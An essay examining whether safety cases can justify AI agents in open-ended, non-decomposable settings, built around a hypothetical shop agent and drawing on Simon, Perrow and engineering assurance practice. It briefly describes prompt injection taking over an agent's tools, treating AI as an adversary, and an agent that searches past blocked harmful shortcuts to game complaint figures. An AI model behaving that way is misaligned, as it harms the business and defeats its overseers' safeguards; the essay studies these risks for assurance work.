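# Can safety cases be built for AI agents in complex environments that cannot be broken into parts?

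## What a safety case is, and what kind of agent it would have to cover

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write them, usually before a decision such as whether to start up the system, and a regulator or other reviewer then checks the reasoning for faults. AI developers have begun to adopt the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and that the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. It is much less clear whether the method can work for AI agents, which act through software tools in surroundings that nobody has fully described.

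The most important words in the definition are "acceptably" and "context" (the use and the setting). *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains "acceptably" by noting that absolute safety is unattainable, so a safety case has to compare the system with some level of risk that people will tolerate. Context matters because almost anything is dangerous if used in the wrong way. Kelly's example is a house brick, which no one could argue is safe without first establishing what people will do with it.

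In a safety case, the argument matters as much as the evidence. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and often found hundreds of pages of analysis with very little explanation of how it related to the conclusion. Kelly concluded that a document titled "Safety Case" is not necessarily a safety case.

### Hazard, risk and how much is enough

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. The example in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, is water on a staircase. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so the same puddle is a bigger risk on a busy hospital staircase than on one that nobody uses. Residual risk is the risk that remains once precautions are in place, and a safety case has to justify it.

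British law mostly treats residual risk as acceptable if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The operator must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

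This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which an operator can skip any precaution that costs more than it saves. Under ALARP the operator may have to adopt such a precaution anyway, and the larger the risk, the more excess cost the operator has to bear. There is no formula for weighing risk against cost, and in most cases inspectors just compare the operator's precautions with established good practice. When a new technology has no established good practice, as is nearly the case for AI agents now, HSE tells its inspectors to weigh the risk against the cost directly.

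Some safety cases argue that risk is below a numerical threshold, either alongside ALARP or in place of it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched a case for a large general-purpose model in which "unacceptable risk" meant an annual chance of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The figure was only an illustration, but readers can tell what would count as failing a threshold of this kind.

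### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation required them from 1965, according to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. The early ones were narratives that described the plant and explained why it was built that way. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers found no good way to fit a computer system into the narrative. This was part of the reason they began to require structured safety cases, which argue explicitly from the evidence to the conclusion.

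Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, and regulations made in 1992 required one for every installation. From the end of November 1995, no installation could legally operate in British waters without a case that HSE had accepted. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to know how much of that fall the safety cases caused. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) includes a survey of 21 companies. Nine traced their safety management directly to the new regulations, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report.

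One manager in that survey complained of having to write a separate case for each of the company's installations when some of them were identical in design. The rule follows from the definition, because a safety case covers one installation in its own place, and two identical rigs can stand in different seas with different crews. *Safety cases*, the guide that inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use, similarly says that a nuclear case should state which facility or activity it covers, how long it is valid, and what assumptions it makes. The case also has to be updated as the plant changes. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a document that begins with development and lasts until decommissioning.

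The method has failed badly at least once. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that the case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated. These included the fatal risk that fuel could reach a very hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression. The engineers who flew and maintained the aircraft had taken no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave agreed with safety engineers at the University of York that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, which leaves room to admit what is still wrong, rather than that the system is safe. The concern about paperwork persists. In June 2026 ONR, in *Nuclear safety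 cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), presented its new guide as part of an effort to make nuclear safety cases practical working documents again.

### How engineers draw the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram notation that breaks a top claim into sub-claims until each one rests on evidence. Researchers at York devised it in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now publishes the rules. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines these elements:

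- A goal is a claim, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures".
- A strategy describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the goals beneath it, for instance that the author will take the hazards one at a time.
- A solution, despite its name, is a pointer to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
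- A justification gives the author's reason for thinking a claim or a strategy appropriate.

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument below the claim or strategy it is attached to.

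With each branch in the diagram, the author makes a strong claim that the lower goals, if all true, are enough to make the upper goal true. Drawing the branch does not establish that claim. SCSC states explicitly that the notation records the author's argument and that judging it is left to the reader. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts yards long and warned that people take false comfort from complexity.

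The main alternative is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), which the London firm Adelard developed. Its diagrams look much like GSN diagrams with different shapes and reversed arrows. The real difference, according to Rushby, is that CAE expects the author to give an argument at each step, along with a "side-warrant" stating the conditions under which that kind of step is valid. GSN lets the author go straight from a goal to its sub-goals if the reasoning seems obvious.

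A programmer might argue that software will never raise a run-time error because none of its components will. The same reasoning fails for an aeroplane because, as Rushby points out, safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings do not guarantee a safe aircraft. An author who argues from parts to whole in CAE has to write down why the system resembles the software in this respect and not the aeroplane. GSN allows this explanation but does not require it.

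### The agent

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, which let its outputs change the world. Software treats some of the model's text as commands, carries them out, and returns the results to the model, which then writes the next command. The loop continues until the model stops or is stopped.

A personal assistant built this way might browse the web, send email and make purchases for whatever errands its user thinks of. This is an example of open-ended deployment, in which nobody fixes in advance the tasks or situations the agent will meet. Buhl and colleagues expected this to be the usual setting for safety cases about the most capable models. Open-ended deployment makes it hard to specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its developer argues that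 it is safe. For a driverless taxi, these conditions might include certain streets, a top speed and the kinds of weather in which it may drive. A developer can specify conditions for an agent too, such as which mailbox it will read, but would find it much harder to describe the messages people will send there.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to read and answer customers' mail, issue refunds of up to £200 each, edit product pages and run scripts on the order database. The agent takes about 240,000 actions a year, or about 660 a day. The owner will leave it running if someone can show that it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing losses above £50,000 in a year.

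The agent could cause £50,000 of losses in two ways. It could issue 250 wrongful refunds at the full £200, or about one for every thousand actions. The £200 limit doesn't apply to scripts, so it could also run a single bad command that scrambles a few weeks of orders, which might cost more than £50,000.

A first GSN fragment for the owner's claim could run as follows.

- **Goal G1:** The chance that the shop agent causes losses above £50,000 in a year is below 1 in 1,000.
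  - **Context C1:** "The shop agent" means one version of the model, with its present instructions, tools and permissions.
  - **Context C2:** The operational design domain is this shop's mailbox, product pages and order database, at about 240,000 actions a year.
- **Strategy S1** (supports G1): Argue over each hazard on the list.
  - **Assumption A1:** The list contains every credible hazard.
- **Goal G2** (under S1): The chance that wrongful refunds cost more than £16,000 in a year is below 3 in 10,000.
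  - **Solution Sn1:** Tests in which the payment system refuses refunds above £200, and an audit of past refunds.
- **Goal G3** (under S1): The same limits hold for losses from wrong prices and descriptions on product pages.
  - **Solution Sn2:** A record of past edits and the errors in them.
- **Goal G4** (under S1): The same limits hold for losses from scripts that damage the order database.
  - No evidence yet. GSN marks such a goal with a hollow diamond, for "undeveloped".

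The figures in the lower goals are chosen so that they add up to the top one. If none of the three hazards costs more than £16,000, the year's total is at most £48,000. A total above £50,000 therefore requires at least one of them to pass £16,000. Writing L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the year's losses from the three hazards, in pounds:

$$P(L_1+L_2+L_3 > 50{,}000) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{3} P(L_i > 16{,}000) \;<\; 3 \times 0.0003 = 0.0009$$

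This is just under the 1 in 1,000 the owner asked for. The inequality holds even if the hazards tend to occur together, for example because one forged email triggers both a run of refunds and a bad script.

The evidence does not establish G2. Sn1 helps by showing that no single refund can exceed £200, but G2 concerns the total over a year, and 81 wrongful refunds of £200 would break it. The audit is evidence about the total, but it covers perhaps a year or two of trading, which is too short to support a claim that allows only three bad years in ten thousand.

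The arithmetic doesn't help with A1 either. If the agent can also lose money by promising customers free replacements, that loss counts towards the £50,000 but is missing from the sum. A1 is the first of five assumptions that this kind of case needs: that the hazards can be listed, or any unlisted ones bounded; that the conditions of use can be described and sampled; that safe parts make a safe whole; that someone knows how the safeguards fail together; and that the system stays as it was when analysed. GSN lets an author write each assumption in an oval, and its rules don't require any evidence for it.

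## What it means for a system to be decomposable

The shop owner's safety case takes refunds, product pages and scripts one at a time. Its arithmetic allows for losses that occur together, but its evidence doesn't. For example, an audit of past refunds is a poor guide to future ones if the agent has since changed the prices. How well a part-by-part analysis works depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, made this idea precise.

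Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system decomposable when one can treat its parts as independent. His example is a rare gas, in which the forces between molecules are weak enough to ignore for many purposes. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts interact weakly but not negligibly. Over a short period, each part behaves roughly as if the others were absent. Over a long period, the other parts affect it, but only through aggregates such as their averages, so an analyst can still leave out their internal details.

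These results come from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which showed that two simpler systems added together can represent a nearly decomposable system. The first is a set of fully independent parts and describes the short run. The second has a single variable for each part and describes the long run. A system is non-decomposable for a given purpose if every way of grouping its parts leaves the links between groups too strong for this representation to work.

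### Four rooms in a row

Simon's illustration is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, after several hours the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

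A smaller building is enough to show this with numbers. Four rooms stand in a row, with a thin wall between rooms 1 and 2 (the north pair), another between rooms 3 and 4 (the south pair), and a thick wall between rooms 2 and 3. Through a thin wall, a room warms or cools by 1 degree an hour for each degree of difference from its neighbour. Through the thick wall the rate is 0.01. Writing T₁ to T₄ for the temperatures, the equations for the north pair are:

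$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = T_2 - T_1, \qquad \frac{dT_2}{dt} = (T_1 - T_2) + 0.01\,(T_3 - T_2)$$

Subtracting one from the other, and dropping the small term, shows that the difference within the pair shrinks at a rate of 2 per hour. Averaging the two equations instead gives the movement of the pair as a whole, which depends only on the thick wall. The south pair moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the difference between the two averages shrinks at a rate of about 0.01 per hour. The times in which these differences halve are:

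$$t_{\text{within}} = \frac{\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.35 \text{ hours}, \qquad t_{\text{between}} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{0.01} \approx 69 \text{ hours}$$

If the rooms start at 24, 20, 14 and 10 degrees, someone who studied only the north pair would predict that both its rooms settle at 22. The table compares this prediction with what happens when the middle wall is thick, and when a builder replaces it with a thin one like the others.

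| | Room 1 after 2 hours | Room 2 after 2 hours | North average after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the north pair alone | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Thick middle wall (rate 0.01) | 22.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Thin middle wall (rate 1) | 19.2 | 17.9 | 17.0 |

With the thick wall, the prediction is off by about a tenth of a degree after two hours and one degree after a day. Anyone who can tolerate an error of one degree can therefore study each pair alone for a day. With the thin wall, the prediction for room 2 is off by four degrees after two hours. The slowest-fading temperature difference in the building now halves in about 1.2 hours, so each pair no longer has time to settle internally before heat from the other pair matters.

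Near-decomposability is therefore a matter of degree. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) showed how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest link between groups. In the four-room building with the thick wall, treating each pair as a single room gives a halving time of 69.3 hours, and the exact equations give 69.7. Accuracy also depends on how the rooms are grouped. If an analyst put rooms 2 and 3 together, the group boundaries would fall at the thin walls, and analyzing the groups separately would give wrong results within an hour.

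Even with three thin walls, the building is easy to understand because four equations are easy to solve together. A large system may have too many equations to solve this way. Simon suspected that complex systems without a nearly decomposable structure might largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because the calculations would exceed human memory and computing power.

### Why one might expect systems to come apart

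Simon thought that only a tiny fraction of imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, yet such systems are common in nature. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. The other doesn't, so any interruption makes the whole unfinished watch fall apart. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Complex things that evolve or grow therefore tend to consist of stable pieces.

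An agent deployment has no comparable process that favours weak links, and a developer can connect a model to another database in an afternoon. Simon also noted that although most of the economy divides fairly well into industries, consumption has strong links to almost all of them. The language model in the shop agent is in a similar position, because every email, refund and script passes through it.

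Weak links may not be the right test in every field. In *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis on how biochemists study chemical pathways, White (2016) argued that what matters there is whether each part obeys the same causal laws inside the whole as in isolation. The building with three thin walls fails Simon's test but passes this one, because a wall conducts heat the same way wherever it stands. An engineer could measure the walls in a laboratory and calculate how heat would flow through the building. A language model could fail both tests. Its reply to an email can depend on its other instructions and on everything it has read, so a developer who has tested it with one tool can't assume it will use that tool the same way when it has five.

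### Complicated, opaque and emergent systems

Some of the reasons people often give for why AI systems are hard to assess have little to do with decomposability. One is that the systems are complicated, meaning that they have many parts. A watch built from subassemblies is complicated but easy to decompose. Four rooms separated by thin walls are a simple system, but they are hard to analyze separately because conditions in each room affect the others.

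A system is opaque if nobody can inspect its workings. The language model is opaque, but the payment system blocks any refund above £200, however the model arrived at the request, so an engineer can analyse that limit separately from the model.

"Emergent" is harder to define. Wimsatt reports in *Aggregativity* that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how a system's parts are organised, a definition that allows the property to be explained from the parts. The building's slow halving time is emergent in this sense, though it is easy to calculate. Moving the thick wall to one end of the row would cut it from 69 hours to about 52, even though the rooms and walls would be the same.

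Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety itself is not decomposable, because it is much easier to describe for a whole system than for its components, and accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification. If they are right, good test results for a language model are not enough to show that the shop agent is safe, though examining the whole system might still show it.

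### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a related idea by studying accidents, beginning with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* rates hazardous systems on two dimensions. The first runs from linear to complex interactions. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. The second runs from loose to tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, and there is little slack for recovery.

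A system can be interactively complex or tightly coupled without being both. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but linear, since one failure quickly causes others but engineers can understand the sequence. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any of them alone.

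Tight coupling resembles the thin middle wall. Interactive complexity has no counterpart in the building, because the analyst knows every wall. A system that cannot be decomposed, such as a dam, can therefore still be analyzed if people know where its strong links are. Perrow worried most about systems whose strong links nobody has mapped. The shop agent is close to that when it runs scripts, because a command takes effect in seconds and may have been influenced by a sentence in a customer's email.

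Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that society should abandon or drastically redesign the most dangerous ones. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this is too pessimistic. They agree with him that backup devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But they think it is often better to make a system safer by removing links between its parts than by adding backups. They think air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

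Decomposability is therefore partly a design choice. The shop owner could hold each refund for a day before paying it, or have the agent run its scripts on a copy of the database first. These changes would make the agent slower and less useful.

Past accidents give only limited support to the view that unforeseen interactions are the main danger. *Accidents, Normal* attributes the Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that in many disasters people knew about the hazard beforehand and didn't act on it. The Nimrod's safety case also left known risks unresolved. A safety case does little good if managers ignore its contents, even when the system divides perfectly into parts.

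### Splitting a claim is easy

Anyone can split a claim into smaller claims, whatever the system is like. "The shop agent is safe" follows from "it is safe on weekdays" and "it is safe at weekends", but the owner learns nothing from this. A safety case could also include a sub-claim that refunds, page edits and scripts never interact harmfully. This might make the split valid, but all the difficulty would be in the new sub-claim, for which there may be no evidence.

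A split is useful only if the sub-claims are together enough to establish the parent claim and the author can support each of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, try to make the first condition explicit. Their trial safety case is for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. Each split carries an explicit warrant, like the side-warrants in CAE. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and one of those they record challenges a split. They also challenge their own claim about taking the agent down once someone detects a problem, because some of the code it wrote may already be in shipped products.

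An author can sometimes support a claim without knowing how the parts interact. Suppose the shop pays all its refunds, rightful and wrongful, from an account that receives £16,000 a year and cannot be overdrawn. Wrongful refunds then can't cost more than £16,000, whether they come from misread emails, wrong prices or a faulty script, provided the agent can't move money into the account. The drawback of this limit is that in a bad year some customers will have to wait for money the shop owes them.

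### The argument against safety cases for open-ended agents

The five assumptions behind the shop agent's safety case are *listing* (the case lists the hazards, or bounds those it leaves out), *environment* (the author can describe and fairly sample the conditions of use), *composition* (safe parts make a safe whole), *independence* (someone knows how the safeguards fail together) and *stability* (the system stays as it was when analysed). A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, stop or limit harm. Despite its name, the independence assumption allows safeguards to share a weakness, as long as someone knows how much difference that weakness makes.

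The argument against such safety cases adds the premise that open-ended deployments break these assumptions. The conclusion is that a safety case resting on them can't justify its top claim for an agent in open-ended use. If the case needs all five assumptions, this conclusion follows even if only one of them fails.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that agents cannot have safety cases. A safety case may be able to do without the broken assumption, as with the refund account. Assumptions can also fail by a little or a lot. With the thick wall, the assumption that the north pair was on its own was strictly false, but predictions based on it were still accurate to a tenth of a degree for two hours. The dispute is therefore mostly about how badly each assumption fails in a particular deployment, and whether anyone can bound the resulting error.

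Each assumption can fail while the other four hold, so fixing one doesn't fix the rest. For example, the listing assumption fails if the agent copies a competitor's text onto a product page and the shop faces a copyright claim that nobody had thought of, even if the mail is as expected and the agent is working as it did in testing. This assumption doesn't require foreseeing every cause, though. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

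The environment condition fails if the test tasks are a poor guide to the real tasks, even when the owner knows exactly which harms to worry about. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Agents can often do an unfamiliar kind of task, but not safely. The paper's theory and experiments indicate that more training on a subset of tasks may not fix the problem, because the relation between a task and a safe way of doing it can be inherently more complex than the relation between a task and any way of doing it. For instance, an agent might learn to write a working database script long before it learns which scripts are dangerous for this shop.

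*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, illustrates composition with the example of synthesising an illegal drug through steps that are each innocuous. A shop can have the same problem without any criminal intent. Suppose its agent may cut prices on slow-selling goods and refund the difference to anyone who bought an item shortly before a price cut. Each permission is sensible, but together they allow the agent to cut the price of a popular item and leave the shop owing money to hundreds of recent buyers.

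Independence fails if the shop's two checks on refunds both read the same order record. When the record is wrong, both checks approve the payment, even though each did well in separate tests. Stability fails if the supplier replaces the model a month after the owner approved the safety case, even if the case was correct at the time.

Near-decomposability matters more for some of these assumptions than for others. Composition depends directly on the links between parts, and independence on the links between safeguards. Stability is similar to the time limit on the four-room analysis, because a safety case also holds only for a certain period. Listing depends less on near-decomposability, because an author can overlook a hazard even in a system made of entirely separate parts.

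### The objection that the real problem is adversaries

Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to limit the harm from AI systems even if they are trying to cause it, disputes this diagnosis. In a 2024 comment in the forum thread *Buck's Shortform* (2019), Shlegeris argued that safety engineering mostly deals with extremely complicated systems, such as aeroplanes, where the difficulty is managing the complexity. The AI risks for which companies want safety cases involve an adversary, either an AI system or a human. In Shlegeris's view, the systems are fairly simple arrangements of a few parts that are hard to understand. Shlegeris therefore doubted that AI companies should take safety engineering as their main model.

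The objection is right that an adversary changes the calculation. Suppose an odd wording tricks the shop agent into a wrongful £200 refund and turns up by chance in one message in 100,000. Even if all of the agent's 240,000 yearly actions were replies to customers, the shop would lose only about £500 a year. But a cheat who discovers the wording can send it 250 times from different accounts and take £50,000. A fair sample measures how often the wording appeared in past mail, and that frequency no longer predicts the loss.

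The claim that AI systems are fairly simple is weaker, because a system with few parts can still be non-decomposable, as the four rooms are when all their walls are thin. Kroll and colleagues add that counting a large model as one component only seems to reduce the number of interactions, because it groups many components, inputs and human decisions together as one.

Agents also fail without an adversary. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), their failures often result from interactions between models, stored memory, outside services and user interfaces, which makes the root cause hard to trace. The paper describes this only in general terms and does not measure how often such interactions cause failures. The price cuts and refunds in the shop show how such a failure could happen even when everyone is honest.

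The two kinds of danger often mix. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating agents, sorted 61 papers on safety into 23 about functional safety, 29 about attacks and 9 about both. Most of the papers cover only one of the two dangers, but the survey groups the dangers together because each can lead to the other. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email, to take over one of the agent's tools and cause an accident in the machinery that the tool controls. An attacker can do more with one such email when the system's parts affect each other more strongly.

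The objection therefore adds reasons to doubt the five assumptions, but it doesn't offer a different explanation of the problem. An adversary looks for hazards missing from the list, messages missing from the sample and weaknesses that two safeguards share.

Adam Scholl, replying in the same thread, agreed that nobody yet knows how to keep AI systems from becoming adversarial, but thought researchers might learn how. Shlegeris conceded having assumed that a safety case must treat the AI as an adversary. Even if researchers learned to keep the AI from becoming adversarial, the shop would still have dishonest customers. Against them, the results of people trying hard to cheat the agent are much more useful than evidence about its average behaviour. So is a limit like the refund account, which holds whether the cause is an attack or an honest mistake.

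## Hazards that nobody listed

The shop owner's safety case assumes that no hazard matters except the three it lists. If U stands for a year's losses from everything left off the list, the sum from the first section becomes:

$$P(L_1+L_2+L_3+U > 50{,}000) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{3} P(L_i > 16{,}000) + P(U > 2{,}000) \;<\; 0.0009 + P(U > 2{,}000)$$

To guarantee a total below 1 in 1,000, the owner needs the last term to be at most 1 in 10,000, which means being almost certain that no unlisted hazard will cost even £2,000 in a year. The owner could divide the allowance differently, but some of it has to go to hazards that nobody has thought of.

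A clean trading record is some evidence about these hazards, because a loss shows up in the accounts whatever caused it, but the evidence is weak. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), if engineers know only that a system has run for some period without failing, their best estimate of its chance of getting through another period of the same length is about 50%. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, they can expect it to run about ten times longer. The shop owner would have to get that prior confidence from the safety case, which depends on the hazard list.

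### How engineers look for hazards

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant drawings one pipe or vessel at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to what should happen there. For "reverse", they ask what would happen if the liquid flowed backwards. For the shop's refunds, "more" could mean paying too much, "other than" could mean paying the wrong person, and "as well as" could mean sending a replacement on top of the refund.

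Engineers build a fault tree by working backwards from an unwanted event, such as the loss of the order database, to the combinations of causes that could produce it. They also hold workshops where designers, operators and outside experts pool what they have seen go wrong.

A HAZOP team can show that it applied every guide word to every pipe on the drawing, but not that the drawing includes everything that matters. A fault tree covers only the event at the top and the causes its author knew about, and a workshop is limited by its participants' experience. STPA, a newer method that looks for unsafe commands, also starts from an analyst's diagram.

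Engineers therefore repeat the search. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a fire suppression system that protects an aircraft's electronics but can itself fail in dangerous ways. The engineers add those new hazards and search again until the results stop changing, but there may still be hazards they haven't thought of.

Having two teams search separately gives a rough estimate of how many hazards remain. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 25 in total, and the teams have missed two. But the estimate will be too low, because both teams will tend to miss the hazards that are hard for anyone to think of.

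Aviation shows how much depends on this stage. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident was caused by engineers failing to check that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced all the failures to the requirements themselves, and sometimes to the hazard analysis behind them. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements did not properly handle the failure of a single sensor. A failed sensor is easy to imagine, though, so part of this record reflects poor work rather than the limits of the methods.

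Hazards are harder to find in AI systems. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a survey of expert views, quotes Goemans and colleagues, who think it is hard to claim that any safety analysis of a frontier system is complete. Their reasons are that these systems are opaque and open-ended and can take a very large number of different actions. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found risks missing from the list in Anthropic's first risk report and proposed adding a section called "Risks Not Considered".

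### The Moonrise Problem

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the station's radar was picking up its reflection. The designers had not anticipated this. This account comes from Brian Cantwell-Smith's *The Limits of Correctness*, which John Wentworth's *The Moonrise Problem* (2025) quotes. Wentworth uses it to argue against relying on program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. The argument runs as follows:

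1. A proof that a program is correct shows only that it matches its specification.
2. A specification is not much more likely to be right than the program. Engineers who didn't think of the moon when writing the program wouldn't have thought of it when writing the specification either.
3. Proving the Thule software correct would therefore not have prevented the false alarm.

Wentworth also rejects training a machine-learning system to recognise a nuclear attack from examples. There are almost no real examples, and people who invent artificial ones will leave out the same things they would leave out of a specification.

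Wentworth does not discuss safety cases, but the second step applies to them too. A safety case that addresses every hazard on a list depends on that list, just as a proof depends on its specification, and the people who write the list can overlook something like the moon.

However, anyone in 1960 could have listed "the system reports an attack that isn't happening" as a hazard without thinking of the moon. The designers missed a cause of that hazard. The safeguard that worked didn't depend on knowing the cause, either. The officials who met to assess the warning doubted it because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York, tensions were fairly low and the system was new. Cantwell-Smith worried that later systems would make launch decisions within seconds, which would leave no time for such doubts. A shop agent that runs scripts without waiting for approval also leaves people no time to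 question its decisions.

An author can make a hazard list complete by making its entries broad, but the evidence then has to cover causes that nobody has named. For example, "The agent loses money" covers every loss in the shop owner's claim, but it is hard to know what to test. A narrower entry, such as "The agent misreads an order number and refunds the wrong order", is easy to test but covers very little.

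Wentworth thinks the Moonrise Problem can be solved in principle. The proposed solution would start with a future AI system that predicts all kinds of raw data well, from radar readings to newspaper headlines, even in unfamiliar situations. Researchers would look for its internal representation of the start of a nuclear exchange. They would then try to prove that this representation matches a real pattern in the world, meaning that any better model would have to agree with the representation wherever it had already predicted correctly. They would also try to prove that many different systems, ideally including the human brain, would represent the same thing separately from everything else. With these proofs, the warning system could rely on that representation even if its engineers had not foreseen moonrises.

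Wentworth isn't sure that these are the right properties to prove, and assumes a training method that nobody has discovered. The human concept could also stop fitting the world, as "car" and "truck" would if manufacturers started selling every kind of vehicle in between. The system could at least detect that problem and call a person. Until someone develops such proofs, people writing safety cases have to rely on a list of hazards that may be incomplete.

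### Agents that search

An incomplete list is a bigger problem when the system searches for ways to reach a goal. Suppose ten harmful shortcuts would make the shop's complaint figures look better, and the owner has listed and blocked nine. If the software takes shortcuts only by accident, and all ten are equally likely and equally harmful, the blocks prevent 90% of the harm. But an agent told to reduce complaints may try one approach after another until the figures improve. Blocking nine shortcuts then makes it more likely to use the tenth, so the blocks may prevent very little harm.

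This can happen whenever an agent has a goal, some freedom in how to pursue it, and feedback on what works, even if it doesn't want to harm the shop. An agent that runs for weeks with access to scripts has far more opportunity to search than one that answers one email and stops. A hazard list that was good enough for one model may be inadequate for a more capable successor that searches better.

### Counting doubts

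One response is to give up on proving the list complete and keep looking for reasons to doubt the case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, base a theory of confidence on this idea, which goes back to Francis Bacon. On their account, confidence in a claim grows as people identify and remove reasons to doubt it. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

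- A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the conclusion. Tweety is a penguin.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat.
- An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence standing but breaks the step to the conclusion. Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so.

They then apply the method to a medical device with a keypad. A conventional safety case lists three ways the keypad's design could cause wrong entries: a user might press two keys at once, the markings might be ambiguous, or a single press might register twice. They identify six specific doubts about the claim that the markings are unambiguous, and remove four. They write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six", and do not treat it as a probability. The two remaining doubts are whether the people in the trials were typical and whether the conditions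 of use were typical.

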